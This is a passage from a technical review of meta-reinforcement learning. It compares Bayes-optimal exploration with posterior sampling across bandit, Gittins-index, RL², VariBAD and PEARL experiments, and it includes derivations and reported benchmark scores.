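5. Optimization finds the optimal policy. If it does not, the agent may settle for something simpler, such as always guessing the likelier goal, although the network could have done better.
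6. Test goals come from the same distribution as training goals. Otherwise the agent starts each task with the wrong belief. An agent trained at $p=0.9$ is right to ignore a perfect sign, but if A and B are equally likely in the test, it averages 8 steps where 6 were possible.

Ortega and colleagues themselves call it "a very strong assumption" that training reaches the optimum. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) repeats the result under the same conditions, that the network is sufficiently expressive and that training fully converges.

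Even if all six premises hold, they constrain the agent's behavior only after histories it reaches. An agent that always reads the sign never arrives at B without having read it. If an experimenter places the agent at B without letting it read the sign, the argument does not imply anything about what the agent will do.

In practice it is hard to tell whether a network cannot represent the optimal policy or just wasn't trained well enough. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained several kinds of network on prediction tasks with known Bayesian answers. In one task, the network received pairs from a random one-to-one mapping of 20 inputs to 20 outputs, and each pair ruled out possibilities, much as an empty cell does in the corridor. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, came within 0.009 bits of the correct uncertainty. A transformer,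 which looks back over the whole sequence instead of compressing it into a fixed memory, came within 0.007. A plain feedforward network missed by 1.85 bits even though it received the whole sequence as input, so access to the history was not enough.

The LSTM did much worse, missing by 0.41 bits, when the hidden quantity changed over time. A fixed goal therefore seems easier for recurrent memory to handle, although these networks only made predictions and never had to choose what to observe. Their failures may also be due to the training rather than a limit of the architecture.

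On bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, Duan and colleagues found that RL² earned an average total reward of 438.9, while a method based on the Gittins index, which approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, earned 463.7. When they trained the same network to copy that method's choices, it performed as well as the method. The network could represent a better policy, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) found that trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones on smaller prediction and bandit tasks.

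### Why copying an expert gives posterior sampling

Ortega and colleagues give one training procedure for a Bayes-optimal agent and another for a posterior sampler. Both use a loop like that of RL², in which the agent chooses its own actions, but they train the network toward different targets.

The Bayes-optimal agent learns from reward. In their version, the network estimates the value $q_t(a)$ of each action, and training moves the estimate for the chosen action toward

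$$r_t+q_{t+1}(a_{t+1})$$

the reward just received plus the estimate for the next action. Over many tasks, this carries the benefit of reaching the right goal sooner back to the first step into the alcove. The agent acts almost at random early in training and only gradually comes to favor the actions with the highest estimates, which gives it time to try the detour.

The posterior sampler learns from an expert who knows the goal. At each step the expert supplies the probabilities $\pi_g(a\mid h)$ with which it would act, and training rewards the agent for predicting them. The agent has to make one prediction for all the goals that fit its history, and the best one is the average of the experts, weighted by the belief:

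$$\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_g b(g)\,\pi_g(a\mid h)$$

This is posterior sampling with a new draw at every step. No expert enters the alcove, so the trained agent doesn't either. Ortega and colleagues suggest updating the belief less often, for instance once per episode, to keep the agent from wavering between the two ends, but it still would not enter the alcove.

The network that copied the Gittins method learned to explore well because that method was not given the payout rates and had to explore too. Demonstrations from an expert who already knows the answer don't show how to act without knowing it.

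The derivation above also depends on who chooses the actions during training. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who always opens the box with the prize. A model fitted to recordings of the expert learns that the box someone opens contains the prize. If the model then picks a box itself, it predicts a prize with certainty, though the real chance is one half. In the derivation, $W(h)$ canceled because the agent chose its actions without knowing the goal. The expert's choices depend on the goal, so they carry evidence about it and the factor no longer cancels. To avoid this error, the model must treat its own actions as interventions and learn only from their effects. It learns to do this automatically when it chooses its own actions during training.

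### Removing recurrence, memory and long-term credit

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, asked what an agent needs in order to explore when trained only to maximize reward. They proposed that the same task must recur for several episodes, the agent must remember earlier episodes, and training must credit an action with reward from later episodes. They then weakened each condition in turn.

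Their agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained language model fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action from a record of past actions, observations and rewards. One environment was a bandit with three arms. The other was Frozen Lake, a grid with holes, where reaching the goal after $t$ steps earns $1/t$. After every episode, a new task replaced the old one with probability $1/n$, so a task lasted $n$ episodes on average. The training data came from random actions, so the agent did not have to discover useful exploration through its own choices, which is one of the harder parts of meta-training.

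In the standard setup, $n$ was 30, the agent could look back over 1,024 tokens (the units the model reads its record in), and reward from the next episode counted 0.9 times as much as reward from the current one. The scores below are total reward per task, scaled so that random play gets 0 and an agent that knows the task gets 1.

| Setup | Three-armed bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.704 | 0.670 |
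| 10 episodes per task | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 episodes per task | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 episode per task | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 256 tokens of context | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 tokens | −0.052 | not given |
| No credit from later episodes | no appreciable drop | 0.408 |

In the standard bandit, Thompson sampling scored 0.614. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without recurrence or memory but can persist without long-term credit assignment.

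The scores collapse without recurrence or memory, but they would have done so whether or not the agent explored. With one pull per task, no policy can beat chance, because nothing distinguishes the arms. An agent that cannot remember which arm gave a reward cannot exploit a good arm even if it finds one.

Exploration can be worthwhile even if the task never recurs. In the sign example, the agent has only one episode, but it should still read the sign because the information is useful a few steps later. The related claim in the summary of *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, that an agent with only one chance should take the action that looks best, holds if that chance consists of one action.

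The result without long-term credit is more surprising. In the bandit, this agent learned only from the reward of the current pull, so by the argument of Ortega and colleagues it should always choose the arm with the highest expected reward under its belief. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the agent instead does what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. If its value estimates vary with irrelevant details of the context, they may behave like random draws from the range of plausible rewards, and picking the highest draw is Thompson sampling. As evidence, they show that the agent's choices varied a lot between runs at first and became more uniform with experience. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof of the mechanism.

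A simpler explanation is that even a greedy agent tries several arms. If every payout rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, an untried arm has an expected payout of 1/2, and an arm that has failed once has 1/3. A greedy agent therefore abandons the failed arm for an untried one, even though it places no value on information. In Duan and colleagues' bandit experiments with 5 arms and 10 pulls, a purely greedy rule earned 6.6, as much as the Gittins method and more than Thompson sampling, which earned 5.7. The greedy rule fell behind the Gittins method only in longer problems, such as the one with 50 arms and 500 pulls, where it earned 402.8 and the Gittins method earned 463.7.

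Rentschler and Roberts did not include a purely greedy baseline, so their scores cannot rule out that the agent acts greedily. The variation between runs cannot rule it out either, because small details of the context could also break ties between arms that look equally good. A more specific test would be to check whether the agent picks each arm with a probability equal to that arm's probability of being the best, as Thompson sampling predicts.

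In Frozen Lake, an agent can use up a whole episode searching before the search leads to any reward. When training did not count reward from later episodes, the agent's score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, well beyond the margins of error of 0.07 and 0.09.

### Whether total reward measures exploration

Rentschler and Roberts measure exploration mainly by total reward, on the grounds that agents that explore find better strategies. But reward also depends on how well the agent uses what it finds. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, split the shortfall in two. If $R^*$ is the highest possible return, $R^\sigma$ the highest return available to someone with the agent's current information, and $R$ what the agent earned, then

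$$R^*-R=(R^*-R^\sigma)+(R^\sigma-R)$$

The first term, the shortfall from missing information, shrinks as the agent explores. The second is the reward the agent gives up by not exploiting what it knows. In the worked example, an agent falls short by 6 in one episode, entirely because it lacks information. In the next episode, its reward is worse even though it has learned something valuable. It falls short by 12, with 3 from missing information and 9 from not exploiting what it knows.

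Reward is also noisy. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested language models on bandits in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, but 10 or 20 runs of 100 pulls were too few to separate good explorers from bad ones by reward. They instead measured how often a model never chose the best arm in the second half of a run, and whether it kept spreading its choices evenly over all the arms.

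*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) defines exploration without reference to reward. One policy explores at least as well as another if its observations are enough to simulate, to any desired accuracy, those the other would have collected. This measures information directly, but it also counts information that is of no use to the agent. For example, a Bayes-optimal agent would walk past a sign if reading it would lose more reward than the information would gain, and it would rank below an agent that stopped to read the sign.

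The three-armed bandit also can't be used for the stricter test of probing, which looks for an action that no informed agent would take. Every arm is the best one for some set of payout rates, so an informed agent could choose any of them. The bandit would need an extra arm like the revealing action in Russo and Van Roy's example.

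## Bandits: learned agents measured against the exact optimum

A bandit is the simplest problem in which an agent has to earn reward while still learning which actions produce it. There is only one state, and the arms differ only in their unknown reward rates, which stay fixed throughout the task. If every reward is 0 or 1 and all rates are equally likely at the start, the agent's belief can be summarized by the number of successes and failures on each arm. Two arms and 20 pulls give 10,626 possible sets of counts, so backward induction is easy. Fifty arms and 500 pulls give about $10^{116}$, which is far too many for it.

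### The Gittins index

In 1979 John Gittins showed that many bandits can be solved without searching that space, because each arm can be given a score that depends only on that arm. Suppose the agent can either take a sure payment of $\lambda$ at every step from now on, or pull the arm first and switch to the sure payment at any later step. The arm's score, called its Gittins index, is the $\lambda$ at which the two options are equally good.

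Take an arm that either pays 1 on every pull or never pays, with equal odds. A single pull settles which it is. With discount factor $\gamma$, the two options are equally good when

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}=\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac12\cdot\frac{\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{2-\gamma}$$

The left side is the value of taking the sure payment forever. The right side is the value of trying the arm. Half the time the arm pays 1 forever, and half the time the agent gets nothing once and takes the sure payment from the next step on. At $\gamma=0.95$ the index is 0.952, although the arm's expected payout is only 0.5. The agent should therefore pass up a sure 0.9 per step to try this arm. At $\gamma=0$, where information has no later use, the index drops to 0.5.

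*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) states the theorem in a general form. If rewards are discounted, the arms are independent, and an arm changes only when the agent pulls it, then a policy is optimal if and only if it always picks an arm with the highest index. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) calls the result remarkable because it replaces one seemingly intractable problem with a separate stopping problem for each arm.

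Looking only one step ahead can lead to a different choice from following the indices. In an example from Scully and Terenin, an agent has an open box containing 10 and two closed boxes that cost 1 each to open, and it can keep the contents of only one box. The first closed box holds 14 or nothing, with equal odds. The second holds 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. After the opening cost, the first box improves on the 10 by an average of 1 and the second by 0.6, so an agent that looks one step ahead opens the first. But the second box has the higher index, 13 compared with 12, and starting with it gives a better average result after costs, 11.4 instead of 11.3.

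Hidden-goal problems can break these conditions. The cells of the corridor, for example, are not independent, since finding one empty makes the others more likely to hold the goal. Movement is another obstacle because it delays reward, and *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey, reported that nobody had found an equivalent of the index for problems with delayed reward.

The theorem also fails under a fixed deadline. With $n$ undiscounted pulls left, the index of the all-or-nothing arm above is $n/(n+1)$, which falls at every step even if the agent does not pull the arm. Lattimore notes that the index strategy is then no longer exactly optimal, but supports it as an approximation for two arms with theory and simulations. This is a problem for the experiments below, which all use episodes of fixed length.

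### What RL² earned in 2016

Duan and colleagues compared RL² with the Gittins method and several other algorithms on bandits whose payout rates were uniform between 0 and 1. One of these algorithms, UCB1, adds a bonus to each arm's estimated payout and pulls the arm with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the agent pulls that arm more often. The researchers tuned the algorithms separately for each setting and gave the Gittins method and Thompson sampling the true distribution of payout rates, which RL² had to learn in training. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandits.

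| Pulls | Arms | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
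| 500 | 10 | 249.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 10 or 100 pulls, RL² earned at least as much as the Gittins method in five of the six settings. This was possible without beating the optimum because the Gittins index is optimal for endless discounted play rather than a fixed number of pulls, Duan and colleagues had to approximate it, and some of the differences are small enough to be noise.

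Posterior sampling can do very poorly when there are few pulls, as in the row with 50 arms and 10 pulls. After one success, the success rate it samples for that arm averages 0.67, but the highest of its 49 samples for untried arms averages 0.98. So it keeps moving on to new arms and earns hardly more than random play. RL² earned 6.8, which it could not have done without going back to arms that had already given a reward.

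At 500 pulls, RL² fell behind the Gittins method. On a scale where random play gets 0 and the Gittins method gets 1, it scored 0.97 with 5 or 10 arms and 0.88 with 50. RL² also fell behind over longer runs on randomly generated MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions. It beat every other algorithm when it had 10 episodes per task (156.2 against 150.2 for the next best), but with 100 episodes it earned 1,913.7, less than the 1,973.9 of an optimistic variant of posterior sampling.

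The same network could learn to copy the Gittins method, so the problem lay in the training, and part of it may have been the objective. Duan and colleagues trained the bandit agents with a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 100 pulls later counted only 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, while the scores in the table weight all rewards equally. This discounting favors agents that stop exploring earlier than is best for those scores. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports a similar pattern in much larger networks, where language models that learned bandits from the signals of a UCB teacher consistently outperformed models that learned from the task reward alone.

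### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

Duan and colleagues compared total rewards. Mikulik and colleagues also examined how agents approached the optimum during training and what their memories contained. They chose 14 tasks with known solutions, each lasting 20 steps. In ten, the agent only predicts the next observation, such as a coin toss, a draw from three categories, or a number from a Gaussian or exponential distribution with an unknown parameter. The other four are two-armed bandits, two with payouts of 0 or 1 and two with Gaussian payouts.

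The agents were LSTMs, with 32 units per layer for prediction and 256 for the bandits. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten of them on each task, for 10 million steps on the prediction tasks and 100 million on the bandits. The optimal predictor applies Bayes' rule. The benchmark bandit player follows the Gittins index with a discount factor of 0.95, which is only close to optimal because the episodes end after 20 steps. For the bandits with payouts of 0 or 1, backward induction over the 10,626 possible sets of win and loss counts would have given the exact optimum.

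On the prediction tasks, they measured the distance between an agent and the optimum as

$$d=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{20}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t^{\mathrm{Opt}}\,\big\|\,\pi_t^{\mathrm{RNN}}\big)$$

where $K=500$ is the number of test episodes and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. For bandits this would be unfair, because several policies can be equally good (with two identical-looking arms, for instance, it doesn't matter which one the agent tries first). There they used the absolute difference in average total reward.

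By these measures, the trained agents were "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimal ones. For the bandits, this means they collected about as much reward, though they may not have pulled the same arms. In illustrative episodes of 30 steps, ten more than in training, the agents still tracked the optimum closely.

To study convergence, Mikulik and colleagues saved copies of the agents throughout training and computed the distances between all ten runs and the optimal agent. The runs differed early in training, then all approached the optimum similarly. They got some steps of the episode right well before others.

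Agents with less memory did worse, as expected from the argument in the previous section. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the LSTM with feedforward networks that received only the last few steps as input, performance was much worse. Extending the input to the whole episode restored nearly all of the lost performance on some tasks, but on others performance leveled off.

### Simulating one agent with the other

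To compare trained and optimal agents on the inside, Mikulik and colleagues treated each as a state machine, with a function $g$ that updates the memory state $s$ after an input $x$ and a function $f$ that produces the output. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if some translation $\phi$ from the states of $N$ to the states of $M$ satisfies

$$\phi\big(g_N(x,s)\big)=g_M\big(x,\phi(s)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_N(x,s)=f_M\big(x,\phi(s)\big)$$

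for every state $s$ that $N$ can reach. In words, it makes no difference whether one updates first and translates afterwards or the other way round, and the outputs agree. If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

Neural networks satisfy this only approximately, so the experiment went as follows:

1. Feed both agents the same history. For bandits, the trained network chose the pulls.
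2. Compress the network's memory, which is 512 numbers for the bandits, to as many dimensions as the optimal agent's state has. For a two-armed bandit with payouts of 0 or 1, that is four.
3. Train a separate small network to translate the states of one agent into those of the other, using 500 episodes.
4. On 500 new episodes, measure how far the translated states are from the real ones (state dissimilarity), and how much the outputs change when the other agent acts from the translated state (output dissimilarity).

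Translating from the trained network to the optimal agent worked very well on both measures. In the other direction, the outputs often did not match. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than they need, such as the order of coin tosses when only the counts matter. A function can easily translate two memory states that differ only in that order into the same counts, but no function can translate those counts back into two different states.

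The method may also add to the mismatch. When Mikulik and colleagues put a translated state into a bandit network, they could set only the few compressed dimensions of its memory and filled in the rest with average values. The network may then have had to act from a state it would never reach on its own.

Surprisingly, even untrained networks had low state dissimilarity on the bandits. The suggested explanation is a "reservoir effect", in which a large recurrent network with random weights very likely ends up in a different state after every different history. The state then still contains the whole history, and a flexible enough translator can work out the counts from it. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated the test on a two-armed bandit and found the same thing.

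This means that the successful direction adds little to the finding that the agents behave optimally. If a network retains its whole history and behaves optimally, the translator can recover the counts, and the optimal agent, given those counts, does as well as the network. The simulation therefore succeeds whether or not the network computes anything like a belief. A conference reviewer of Mikulik and colleagues' paper raised a related concern, that the structural results might be due to the translating network.

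The reverse direction is the harder test, and Kuo and colleagues again found large state dissimilarity there for the trained networks' recurrent layers. The dissimilarity was smaller, both here and on several other tasks, for an agent that learns its memory by predicting upcoming observations and rewards and passes it through a narrow layer. Ordinary RL² still earned close to the optimal reward on the two-armed bandit, so the extra information in its memory did no visible harm there. Another reviewer guessed that it might do harm on unfamiliar tasks, which the experiments did not test.

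Mikulik and colleagues acknowledge that they could compare agents with the optimum only where it can be computed, and that in richer environments it would be hard to generate test histories that cover enough of what might happen. They also leave open what kind of suboptimal agent results when the network cannot represent the optimal policy or training does not reach it. The conference's area chair was more skeptical and thought that such solvable tasks seem "fundamentally different from problems of real significance". One reviewer found the amount of training "eye-watering", and 100 million steps is a lot for a problem with 10,626 sets of counts.

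### When the best policy never explores

The better agents so far have also explored well, but Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied two-armed bandits where exploring may not be worthwhile. One arm always pays 0. The other pays an average of $\mu$, which is drawn for each task from a Gaussian distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and individual payouts vary around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. The agent's lifetime is $T$ pulls. The uncertain arm is usually worse, but if it is better, an agent that finds out early can profit from it for the remaining pulls.

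Their benchmark pulls the uncertain arm $n$ times, forms an estimate $\hat\mu$, and then sticks with whichever arm looks better. Its expected return is

$$-n+(T-n)\,\mathbb E\big[\mu\,P(\hat\mu>0\mid\mu)\big]$$

The first term is the reward lost by exploring, and the second is the reward gained from it afterwards. If payouts don't vary ($\sigma_l=0$), one pull reveals $\mu$. Trying the arm is then worthwhile in any lifetime of at least 4 pulls when $\sigma_p=2$, 14 pulls when $\sigma_p=1$, and 237 pulls when $\sigma_p=0.5$. Noisier payouts make exploring less worthwhile, because the agent needs more pulls to learn the same amount about $\mu$.

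Lange and Sprekeler trained LSTM agents with RL² for many combinations of $\sigma_p$, $\sigma_l$ and lifetime. They tested the agents on bandits with $\mu=-1$, where every pull of the uncertain arm is exploration. The agents fell into the same two regimes as the benchmark. Some explored and adapted, while others always took the safe arm, even in tasks where the uncertain one was better. With longer lifetimes, agents explored under a wider range of conditions, as the benchmark predicts.

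The benchmark isn't quite optimal. Because one arm's payout is known, this is a "one-armed bandit", which Bradt and colleagues solved in 1956 for any fixed number of pulls, according to Lattimore. The optimal agent pulls the uncertain arm as long as that arm's index exceeds the known payout, then switches for good, so it can stop after one very low payout instead of completing a planned number of pulls. Near the boundary between the regimes, the optimal agent may explore in some cases where the benchmark never does.

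Training is also least reliable near that boundary. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting point, with a lifetime of 100 pulls and settings just inside the region where exploring is better. Some explored, and others never pulled the uncertain arm. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike. The networks that never explored had learned the worse of two strategies, but they lost little reward because the two strategies earn nearly the same close to the boundary.

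An agent that never explores may therefore have learned its task perfectly, or its training may have stalled at a suboptimal policy. Its behavior looks the same in both cases, and telling them apart requires calculating how much reward exploring would have yielded under its training conditions.

The same effect appeared in a six-by-six grid with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the medium one was in one of 5 places, and the largest was in one of 11 places further away. After collecting a reward, the agent returned to its starting corner. Agents with short lifetimes kept going back to the small reward without looking for anything better. Agents with longer lifetimes searched first for the medium reward and, with enough time, for the large one. Some switched back to the small reward near the end, when there was too little time left to reach the better one again. Agents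 trained with one lifetime length generally earned less per step when tested with another, so an agent can seem incapable of exploring because it was trained on short episodes, where exploring wasn't worthwhile.

### What bandits leave out

Pulling an arm yields both information and reward, so it is hard to tell which one an agent wanted. The uncertain arm in Lange and Sprekeler's task comes closest to separating the two motives. It loses 1 per pull on average, so an agent that tries it for the sake of later pulls is probing. But an agent that already knew $\mu$ was positive would pull the same arm, so the choice fails the stricter test for probing. In another experiment, Kuo and colleagues avoided this problem by adding an "oracle" arm that is useful only for the information it reveals.

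An agent can't hedge by location in a bandit, because a bandit has no locations. Every arm is equally available at every step, whatever the agent pulled before, so no pull leaves the agent closer to several options than another pull would. A wrong pull also wastes only that pull, whereas an agent that has walked to the wrong goal still has to walk back.

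## Searching for a hidden goal: VariBAD and posterior sampling

On a grid, an agent has to walk to a cell to check it, and it can check other cells on the way. A good search therefore depends on the order in which the agent visits the cells, which makes it easier to tell a Bayes-optimal agent from one that uses posterior sampling. VariBAD, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, is a useful case because they compared it with the exact optimum and could also read out the agent's belief.

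### How VariBAD learns a belief

Unlike RL², which learns from reward alone, VariBAD trains a belief separately. It describes each task by a short vector $m$ (five numbers in the gridworld), and nobody specifies in advance what the numbers mean. The method uses three networks:

1. The encoder, a recurrent network, reads the states, actions and rewards of the current task so far, written $\tau_{:t}$. After every step it puts out a mean and a variance for each component of $m$. These define a Gaussian distribution $q(m\mid\tau_{:t})$, which is the agent's approximate belief.
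2. The decoder receives a value of $m$ drawn from this distribution, together with a state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next state.
3. The policy receives the current state and all the means and variances, and chooses an action.

The policy receives the whole distribution over $m$ because a single sample would not show how much uncertainty about the goal remains.

Training maximizes

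$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\Big[\mathcal J+\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{H^+}\mathrm{ELBO}_t\Big]$$

where the expectation is over tasks, $\mathcal J$ is the expected return, and

$$\mathrm{ELBO}_t=\mathbb E_{q(m\mid\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau_{:H^+}\mid m)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(m\mid\tau_{:t})\,\big\|\,q(m\mid\tau_{:t-1})\big)$$

The first term of the ELBO (evidence lower bound) is high when the decoder can predict the rewards and transitions of the entire trajectory from the belief at time $t$. This includes steps after $t$, which are available during training because the trajectory is already complete. The second term penalizes differences from the previous belief, so the belief should change only as far as the new evidence improves the predictions. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the ELBO relative to the reward objective. In most of their experiments, Zintgraf and colleagues didn't use the reward signal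 to train the encoder, so the encoder and decoder learned from prediction and the policy from reward. Without the decoder and the ELBO, the method reduces to RL².

The decoder made errors when it was trained to predict only the past or only the future. When it predicted only the past, it predicted no reward anywhere until the agent found the goal. This was correct for the cells the agent had visited, and training didn't penalize errors about the others. When it predicted only the future, it sometimes predicted rewards in empty cells that the agent had already checked, since the agent rarely went back to them. When the penalty on changes in the belief used a fixed reference distribution instead of the previous belief, the agent's uncertainty rose after it had found the goal.

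### The 5 × 5 grid

The agent starts in the bottom left corner of the grid, and the goal is equally likely to be in any cell outside the area around the start. A step that ends on the goal earns 1, and any other step costs 0.1. An agent that has found the goal can stay there and earn 1 at every step. After 15 steps the agent returns to the start, and the goal stays where it is. Meta-training counted the return over four episodes, so $H^+=4\times15=60$. (In the conference paper, Zintgraf and colleagues gave this product as 45, which they corrected in the journal version.)

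They trained 20 agents that differed only in their random seed and ran them for six episodes per task. For comparison, they programmed three strategies by hand. One has access to the goal, one is Bayes-optimal, and one uses posterior sampling, drawing a new sample after each target it reaches. The Bayes-optimal strategy matched the one with access to the goal from the second episode on, VariBAD matched it from the third, and posterior sampling needed all six episodes to match it.

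One episode is enough, even though the agent cannot search the whole grid in 15 steps. Suppose the area around the start consists of the starting cell and the three cells that touch it, which leaves 21 candidates. The first step can't reach any of them, but each of the other 14 steps can check a new one, so seven remain. A well-planned search leaves seven that all lie on one shortest route from the start to the opposite corner, such as along the bottom row and up the right-hand side. In the second episode the agent walks this route and reaches the goal as early as an agent that knew where it was. Under this assumption, an agent that knows the goal earns an average of 11.1 per episode, while the Bayes-optimal agent averages 4.0 in the first episode and 11.1 in each one after that.

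Zintgraf and colleagues found the exact Bayes-optimal solution in 4 of the 20 VariBAD agents and in none of the RL² agents. The others came very close, but the cells they left to search in the second episode were not all on a shortest path from the start.

This mistake barely changes the average return. An agent that reaches one of the 21 cells two steps late loses 2.2 if the goal is there and nothing otherwise, or about 0.1 on average, compared with a Bayes-optimal total of about 37 over four episodes. So the close match in return shows that the agents search efficiently, but we need to look at individual paths to see whether they planned a whole episode ahead.

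After the fourth episode, the last one covered in training, RL² got worse again, probably because its memory of 128 numbers became unstable. But VariBAD's belief had settled on the goal and stayed there.

### Reading the belief

The agent doesn't need the decoder after training, but researchers can use it to map the predicted chance of a reward in every cell. In an example that Zintgraf and colleagues call hand-picked but representative, all the candidate cells start as possible. As the agent explores, the probability drops to zero in each cell it finds empty, while the others remain possible. When the agent reaches the goal, only that cell remains possible, and the variances of $m$ fall almost to zero. The predicted probabilities are generally somewhat too high, so the belief only approximates the one Bayes' rule would give.

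The map alone doesn't show whether the agent acts on this information, because the encoder would track visited cells for the decoder even if the policy didn't use them. The agent's path is better evidence. In these tests, the agent chose its actions without randomness and still kept moving to cells it hadn't searched.

### One target per episode

*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) presented PEARL, a learned version of posterior sampling. Its encoder also outputs a Gaussian distribution over a task variable, but the policy uses a single sample from it for a whole episode. The encoder then updates the distribution, and the agent samples again.

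PEARL's policy treats the draw as part of the state, so it can learn from stored experience as well as fresh data. Rakelly and colleagues report that PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer samples for meta-training than earlier methods.

Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, instead gave the policy a representation of the belief, as VariBAD does, but they trained the belief in a more direct way. Whoever runs the meta-training chooses the goals and therefore knows them. A separate belief network can learn to predict the goal $g$ from the history $\tau_{:t}$, with the loss

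$$-\log b(g\mid\tau_{:t})$$

This loss is lowest on average when the network's predictions equal the Bayesian belief. The network needs the labels only during training. The correct belief doesn't depend on which policy produced the history, so the network can also learn from stored data. In early experiments, Humplik and colleagues found that giving samples from the belief to the policy worked less well.

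The VariBAD paper compared its agent with PEARL on a task in which a point moves in a plane and must find a target somewhere on a semicircle. The agent gets a reward only when the point is close to the target. VariBAD covered as much of the arc as it could in each episode and skipped the parts it had already searched. PEARL went to one place on the arc per episode until it happened to hit the target.

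A rough calculation shows how much slower this is. In the version that Zintgraf and colleagues describe, the semicircle has a radius of 1 and the agent is rewarded within 0.2 of the target. The arc is about 3.14 long, and an agent at one point on it covers about 0.4, so checking the whole arc takes at least eight well-spaced visits, and more if the agent picks its targets at random. VariBAD swept along the arc and found the target much sooner than PEARL.

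Humplik and colleagues call their agent's search Bayes-optimal. It does look Bayes-optimal, but they compared it with PEARL, not with a computed optimum. In the gridworld, most agents whose search looked optimal still performed slightly below the optimum.

In the hardest task from Humplik and colleagues, the agent's belief is about a sequence rather than a location. The agent, a rolling ball, has to visit the tiles of a 3 × 3 grid in a hidden order and remember what it tried more than 100 steps earlier. Successive tiles are always neighbors, which leaves 704 possible sequences. The probability that the belief network assigned to the true sequence rose sharply with each new tile the agent discovered. Once the agent knew two tiles, the network also concentrated its probability for the third on their neighbors. Humplik and colleagues made the task learnable by showing the agent random parts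 of the sequence during training. They hid the whole sequence in the tests.

### The best search without memory

In some settings, going to one target per episode is the best an agent can do. Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed tasks in which the agent earns a reward only if it is at the goal on the last step of an episode. They also assumed that the agent remembers nothing until it finds the goal, and then returns there every time.

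Let $p(g)$ be the probability of goal $g$ and $\rho(g)$ the probability that the agent ends an episode there while it is still searching. Finding goal $g$ takes $1/\rho(g)$ episodes on average, so the average over goals is

$$\sum_g\frac{p(g)}{\rho(g)}$$

This sum is smallest when

$$\rho(g)=\frac{\sqrt{p(g)}}{\sum_{g'}\sqrt{p(g')}}$$

The agent should therefore visit goals in proportion to the square root of their probability. Say there are two goals, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The square roots are in a ratio of 3 to 1, so the agent should go to the likelier goal three quarters of the time, and it needs $0.9/0.75+0.1/0.25=1.6$ episodes on average. If it visited the goals in proportion to their probabilities, it would need 2. If it always went to the likelier goal, it would never succeed in the one case in ten where the other goal is the right one.

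All of this depends on the agent not remembering earlier episodes. An agent that remembers its first attempt can try the likelier goal and, if that fails, the other one, which takes only 1.1 episodes on average.

Gupta and colleagues describe the optimal behavior as essentially a version of posterior sampling. In both, the agent picks one goal and sticks with it for the episode. But posterior sampling draws goals in proportion to the belief itself and updates the belief after a miss, so it needs 1.18 episodes in this example. They acknowledge that other learning procedures, or rewards along the way, may call for a different strategy. Their result does not apply to RL² or VariBAD, which both remember where they have searched.

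### Running robots and robot arms

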